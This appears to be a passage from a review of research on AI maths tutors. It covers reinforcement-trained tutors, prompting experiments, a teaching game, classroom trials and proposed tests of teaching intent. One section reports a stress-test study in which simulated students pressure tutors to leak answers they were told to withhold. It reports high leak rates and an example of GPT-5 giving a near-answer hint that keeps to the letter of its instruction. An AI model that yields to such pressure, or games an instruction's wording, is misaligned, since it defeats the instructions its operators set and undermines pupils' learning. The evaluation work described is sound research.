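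During training, the share of turns in which the tutor set independent work also fell to zero. Such work is valuable because teachers withdraw support so that pupils can manage without them later. But EDUARDO's lessons cover one problem and end with a test, so time spent working alone brings no later reward. A tutor trained this way may learn to prepare a student for the next problem without learning to make its own help unnecessary. The share of affirmations hardly changed, because encouragement doesn't affect the reward unless it improves the student's answers.

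Copying human tutors wouldn't have produced the same habits, because the human tutors in the benchmark used about 29% of their moves to tell students things or solve problems with them. Macina and colleagues therefore treat the tutors as a point of comparison rather than a standard.

### Training compared with a good prompt

TutorMoments also allowed a comparison between training and instructions. Each tutor taught once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that contained the benchmark's grading rubric. A Gemini model scored the lessons from 0 to 1 for scaffolding (support that leaves the thinking to the student), rigour and avoiding too much help. Each cell gives the score with the plain prompt, then the score with the rubric.

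| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, EDUARDO's starting model | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO was the best of these tutors at scaffolding and avoiding too much help, and close behind Claude on rigour. With the rubric, the general models taught much better, and both Claude and Gemini overtook EDUARDO on rigour and avoiding too much help. The general models could therefore already teach well, but did not do so by default. This also qualifies the earlier pessimism about prompts, although the rubric was unusually helpful because it matched the grading exactly.

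Adding the rubric to the prompt hardly changed EDUARDO's mix of moves, though its score for rigour still rose. Even without the rubric, EDUARDO's mix was closer than any other model's to the average for models that had seen it. Training had therefore given the tutor default habits that its starting model showed only when a prompt described them. A default is closer to an intention to teach than behaviour that has to be described each time. But a tutor that always asked for reasons, regardless of what the pupil needed, would also be hard to change with a prompt, so the stability could come from either a teaching goal or a fixed routine.

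The study's main limitation is the student, a single frozen model that the researchers used to train every tutor. It has no feelings, no humanlike memory and none of the misconceptions that children develop. A tutor could become good at correcting that model's particular errors. The researchers also tested only mathematics, and only problems closely related to the ones in the lessons.

Results from other conversations are mixed. In MathDial, where human teachers taught simulated students, training raised the share of the 27B tutor's replies that scored above the teacher's from 82% to 89%. In Eedi, a collection of conversations with real pupils, the share went from 84% to 82%, a difference that could be chance. Smaller EDUARDO tutors improved more on Eedi, from 39% to 72% for the 4B model, but their starting models were much weaker. In both collections, the tutor wrote a single reply in the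 middle of someone else's lesson, and no pupil answered it.

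## Whether trained tutors behave as if they mean to teach

A tutor that writes one good reply in the middle of someone else's lesson may behave differently when the pupil responds. If it means to teach, it should work out what the pupil doesn't know, hold back help when that serves learning, and keep doing so when the pupil objects. Researchers have tested models on each of these behaviours, though rarely the same model on all three, and trials with people have measured whether they learned.

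### Working out what a learner doesn't know

A tutor can choose what to teach next by reasoning about what the learner knows, which psychologists call mentalising, or by following a simpler rule. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested which method language models use, with a game that some of the same researchers had designed for people.

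The game's board is a set of circles joined by lines, and each circle is worth some points. A learner starts at the top and moves down, collecting points, but knows only some of the lines. The teacher sees the whole board and one path the learner has taken, then reveals one line to help the learner plan a better path. Nobody tells the teacher which lines the learner already knows.

In an example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for 4 points. The second circle also has a line to a circle worth 3. The learner can't have known about that line, or they would have taken it and earned 6 points. Revealing it therefore adds 2 points. Another route goes through circles worth 2, 0 and 3, for 5 points, but it uses two lines that the learner didn't take. Revealing the second line helps only if the learner already knows about the first.

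An ideal teacher would give each line x the value

U(x) = Σ P(K | path) · [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

Here K is a set of lines the learner might know, P(K | path) is the probability of that set given the path the learner took, V is the best score the learner can plan for with those lines, and the sum is over all possible sets. Suppose the teacher at first thinks the learner has a 50% chance of knowing each line. Given the path, there is about a one-in-three chance that the learner knows the first line of the 5-point route but not the second. Revealing the second line is therefore worth about 0.33 points, while revealing the line to the 3-point circle is worth 2. The study's teaching score divides the value of the chosen line by the value of the best one, so revealing the second line would score about 0.17.

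Harootonian and colleagues compared the ideal teacher with several simpler ones:

- Two teachers reason less about the learner. One accepts any set of lines that makes the path possible, even if the learner would have had a better option, and the other ignores the path.
- Some follow rules of thumb, such as revealing the line that joins the most valuable circles, or a line near the bottom of the board.
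- Two treat the board as a puzzle and value a line by the routes that run through it, without considering a learner at all.

In the example, the rule about valuable circles picks the same line as the ideal teacher. If the first circle were worth 4 instead of 2, the rule would pick the line between the first two circles, which the learner has just used.

Each language model played the game many times, with 40 rounds per run and no feedback. The researchers then worked out which type of teacher best explained the choices in each run. People had fallen into two groups, one that reasoned about the learner and did well, and one that used rules of thumb and did worse. Most of the language models scored close to the ideal teacher, and the ideal teacher also best explained their choices. The results were more mixed for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The boards that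 were hard for people were also hard for most models, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 for seven of the models.

A second experiment added an exercise before each of 15 practice rounds. Some teachers had to mark three lines that the learner probably didn't know, while others marked three lines attached to the most valuable circles. Everyone then taught without the exercise on five boards where the rule of thumb about valuable circles was misleading. In the earlier study with people, marking unknown lines had improved their teaching, even after the exercise stopped. Marking lines attached to valuable circles had pushed people towards the rule of thumb.

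The models did both exercises well, but marking unknown lines didn't reliably improve their teaching. Several taught worse after an exercise, especially the one about valuable circles. So a model can identify what a learner doesn't know when asked, but still not make better use of that information when choosing what to teach.

Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model could have learned a shortcut from paths to good choices, and so appear to mentalise without representing what the learner knows. They suggest testing models on boards where shortcuts fail, and with learners who don't choose the best path they know. Such learners would also be more like real pupils. A pupil who turns 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25 is following a wrong rule, rather than making the best use of incomplete knowledge.

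The game is also better evidence of what models can do than of what they aim to do, because the instructions told the model to help the learner, each round had a new learner, and no learner replied.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

A model can represent a user's wishes without acting on them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they made, such as a birdhouse. Each message had two versions, one in which the sender wanted recognition and one in which the sender wanted criticism. Both versions ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause revealed what the sender wanted.

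Kwon trained probes to read this wish from the internal activity of six open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were right almost every time, even for phrasings that were not in their training data, while a program that used only which words appeared did no better than chance. When senders only implied the wish, such as by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probes were right 87% to 95% of the time.

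The models' replies were less reliable. Three of the six offered unwanted feedback to between 35% and 43% of senders who wanted recognition. When Kwon pushed these models' internal activity in a direction related to the sender's wish, they gave suitable replies 85% to 98% of the time, so the information was available for them to use. In one model, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted worked nearly as well. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for cut suitable replies from 65% to 45%.

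The intervention was also rather blunt. In one Qwen model, it reduced feedback to senders who had asked for criticism from 77% to 7%.

The same gap between representing a user's wish and acting on it could exist in tutoring. A chatbot might represent that a pupil wants to understand an equation and then solve it for them anyway. Since a teaching goal is a disposition to act, finding the pupil's wish inside a model isn't enough to show that the model has a teaching goal. However, wanting praise for a birdhouse is very different from wanting to learn algebra, and larger models may act on users' wishes more consistently.

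### Pupils who press for the answer

Most tests of AI tutors use students who cooperate. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors with simulated students who tried to get the answer. The tutors had the solutions to 240 maths word problems, with instructions never to reveal them and a warning that the student would try to persuade them.

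When the researchers only prompted a language model to play such a student, it played the part badly, often following the tutor's hints and solving the problem itself. They therefore trained a second version on examples of students pressing for answers. The table shows how often each tutor gave away the final answer.

| Tutor | Prompted student | Student trained to press | Student trained to press, tutor reasons before replying |
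|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10% | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen 32B | 4% | 70% | 3% |
| Qwen 7B | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| TutorRL 7B | 17% | 83% | not tested |

TutorRL's developers trained it to raise a student's success without giving away solutions, but it gave them away about as often as Qwen 7B, the general model it was built on. In the conversations where this happened, TutorRL took 8.7 turns on average to give away the solution, compared with 6.3 for Qwen. The training seems to have delayed this without preventing it, perhaps because TutorRL had little practice with students who wanted only the answer. A test that stopped after five turns would have made both tutors look less likely to give away solutions than they were.

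Size alone didn't help, since a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave way 80% of the time. Asking it to plan its guidance before each reply reduced this to 8%. Qwen 7B also gave way outside mathematics, 88% of the time on both programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about philosophy, law, economics and health.

GPT-5 was much firmer with the same trained student, revealing the answer only 4.6% of the time. Newer models are probably at least as good at following an instruction not to give the answer away. But in one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11, which left the student almost nothing to work out. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as giving the answer away, because it followed the instruction. A tutor that cared about the reason for the instruction would have avoided such a hint.

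A tutor's refusal to reveal the answer in this test is evidence that it follows instructions, not that it means to teach, because its instructions and good teaching both called for refusing. Zhao and colleagues accept that a tutor should ideally judge when to reveal an answer, but their test has no cases where revealing it would be right, so a tutor that refused every student would get a perfect score.

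### Pupils who have had enough

The trial of Google's LearnLM in British schools shows the opposite fault. The tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts sent 76.4% of them with no changes or only tiny ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the most common purpose of the edits, accounting for 44.3% of them, was to adjust the pace of the conversation so that it didn't exasperate the pupil.

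All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised the problem of pacing, and the researchers describe LearnLM as relatively inflexible in applying its teaching principles. One tutor said LearnLM wanted to "dig a little deeper" after a pupil had found the answer, when the pupil only wanted to leave. Another question might still have been good teaching, since a pupil can get an answer right without understanding it.

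LearnLM's instructions partly explain this, because they called for a Socratic approach. They also included the pupil's mistake and the misconception behind it, so the trial didn't test whether LearnLM could identify them. The instructions included nothing about earlier sessions, so LearnLM couldn't take them into account, as a human tutor who had already helped the pupil could.

### Whether people learn

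Randomised trials give the best evidence of whether tutoring works, if learners are eventually tested without the AI. A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school showed why such a test is needed. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper that preceded the 2025 journal article, describes two tutors built on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had extra instructions to protect learning and gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students practised mathematics with the tutors and then took an exam without them.

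In the LearnLM trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through short sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to receive prewritten hints after a mistake and the others to receive tutoring. The platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. The strictest measure was whether pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly before getting any help with it.

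Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode for some of their lessons over about eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had planned, and an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, set and scored the tests.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All of them took a test without AI right afterwards and another about a week later.

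| AI tutor | Comparison | Result with help available | Result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain chatbot | No AI | 48% better in practice | 17% worse in the exam |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | No AI | 127% better in practice | About the same in the exam |
| LearnLM, supervised | Human tutors | 93.0% corrected their mistake, against 91.2% | 66.2% right on the next topic, against 60.7% |
| Gemini, in teacher-led lessons | Usual lessons | Not measured | 0.26 standard deviations higher |
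| ChatGPT | Other resources | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | 0.28 standard deviations higher at once, 0.21 a week later |

The Turkish results suggest that students' performance while using a tutor is a poor way to judge it. The plain chatbot improved their performance in practice but harmed their learning. The guarded tutor improved practice far more, yet its students did only about as well in the exam as those who had never had AI.

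The British and Sierra Leonean results are more encouraging, though neither separates the model's effect from other influences. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range was from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Its lead over prewritten hints, after which pupils scored 56.2%, was much more certain. The tutors' edits may have contributed to LearnLM's results, and some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from it, which they may have used in their own sessions.

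In Sierra Leone, the gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google credits the combination of teachers, partners and Gemini, and the trial can't separate their effects. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, but students focused on getting answers in only 5% of conversations, so they rarely pressed it for solutions.

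The undergraduates' results show that people can learn from a chatbot that doesn't act as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments, covering several kinds of AI, and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. In their own trial, the advantage a week later could be due to chance, and some of the immediate advantage may have come from students breaking the rules during the first test, which those who could use AI did more often.

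The way students used a plain chatbot probably helps explain why it helped in one trial and harmed in another, though differences in age, subject and task may matter too. Contractor and Reyes read the undergraduates' conversations and found that 61% of those who used ChatGPT had it work with them, mostly by explaining things. Another 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but the essays they wrote without help a week later were no better.

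These students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't prove that their choices caused the difference. Experiments that randomly choose which learners to steer are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which used methods such as written guidance or a tutoring prompt to get learners to work with the AI. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

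### What a learning gain leaves open

If pupils randomly assigned to a tutor do better on an unaided test, the tutoring worked, but that doesn't show that the tutor meant to teach. Pupils would also learn from a good textbook. When undergraduates asked ChatGPT for explanations, the aim of learning was their own, and the same chatbot wrote essays for students who wanted essays.

Both tutors in the Turkish experiment used GPT-4, and the harm largely disappeared when the researchers added instructions and teachers' hints. The people who wrote these wanted students to learn, but GPT-4 could have followed them without sharing that aim.

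Trials measure a tutor's effect on pupils by comparing those who have the tutor with those who don't. To test for intention as Ward and colleagues define it, researchers would instead have to vary whether the pupil is going to learn anyway and see if the tutor behaves differently.

Training on the results of trials could, however, give a tutor's behaviour a teaching function. Google plans to link particular tutoring moves to learning outcomes in later trials, and could then train Gemini to use the moves that helped students. Even then, Gemini might keep asking questions when a particular pupil needed something else.

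### Four explanations for good tutoring

A model that teaches well may be obeying a prompt, imitating tutors in its training text, following a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing the goal that the pupil learns. Several of these can be true at once, just as human teachers follow a syllabus, copy colleagues and have habits, and still want their pupils to learn. To tell which ones guide a tutor, researchers need situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives one situation for each pair of explanations, using the pupil who is solving 3x + 5 = 20.

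| Explanations | What to change | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience or imitation | Tell the tutor to use a method that human tutors rarely use, such as showing only wrong solutions | An obedient tutor uses it, while an imitator drifts back to ordinary tutoring |
| Obedience or habit | Remove the instruction to tutor | An obedient tutor gives x = 5, while one with a habit still gives hints |
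| Obedience or a goal | Tell the tutor to give only hints, and bring in a pupil whom hints don't help | An obedient tutor keeps giving similar hints, while one with a goal looks for a better way or reports that hints aren't working |
| Imitation or habit | Compare the tutor's moves with human tutors' moves in the same situations | An imitator shares their faults, while a habit differs from their practice in the direction that training rewarded |
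| Imitation or a goal | Bring in a learner unlike any in the training text, such as one who uses an invented notation | An imitator makes the usual moves, while a tutor with a goal keeps adjusting until the learner makes progress |
| Habit or a goal | Show that the pupil can already solve such equations alone | A habit continues, while a tutor with a goal stops or moves on to something the pupil can't do |

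General chatbots taught much better when their prompt contained a grading rubric, which suggests that much of their tutoring comes from following instructions. The EDUARDO tutor asked guiding questions even with a plain prompt, so detailed instructions don't explain its style. It also told students things less often than human tutors did, which we wouldn't expect from simple imitation. Either a trained habit or a goal could explain both of these EDUARDO results.

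Most of the evidence that could suggest models aim to teach, rather than imitate teaching, comes from the game with circles and lines, where they chose well on boards they had probably never seen. But Harootonian and colleagues can't yet rule out a shortcut that works on all such boards. A harder test would use a learner who sometimes takes a worse path than the best one they know, because the tutor would have to notice that this learner's path doesn't always show what they know.

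LearnLM's extra questions seem more likely to come from obedience or habit than from a goal, though its supervisors saw only that the pupils had the right answers. A fairer test would compare two pupils who both write x = 5, send the same messages and show the same impatience, but one has already solved ten similar equations alone and the other has guessed the answer after several failed attempts. A tutor that means to teach should let the first pupil go and try to keep the second a little longer. The tutor's prompt would have to include the pupils' earlier work, which it did not in the British trial.
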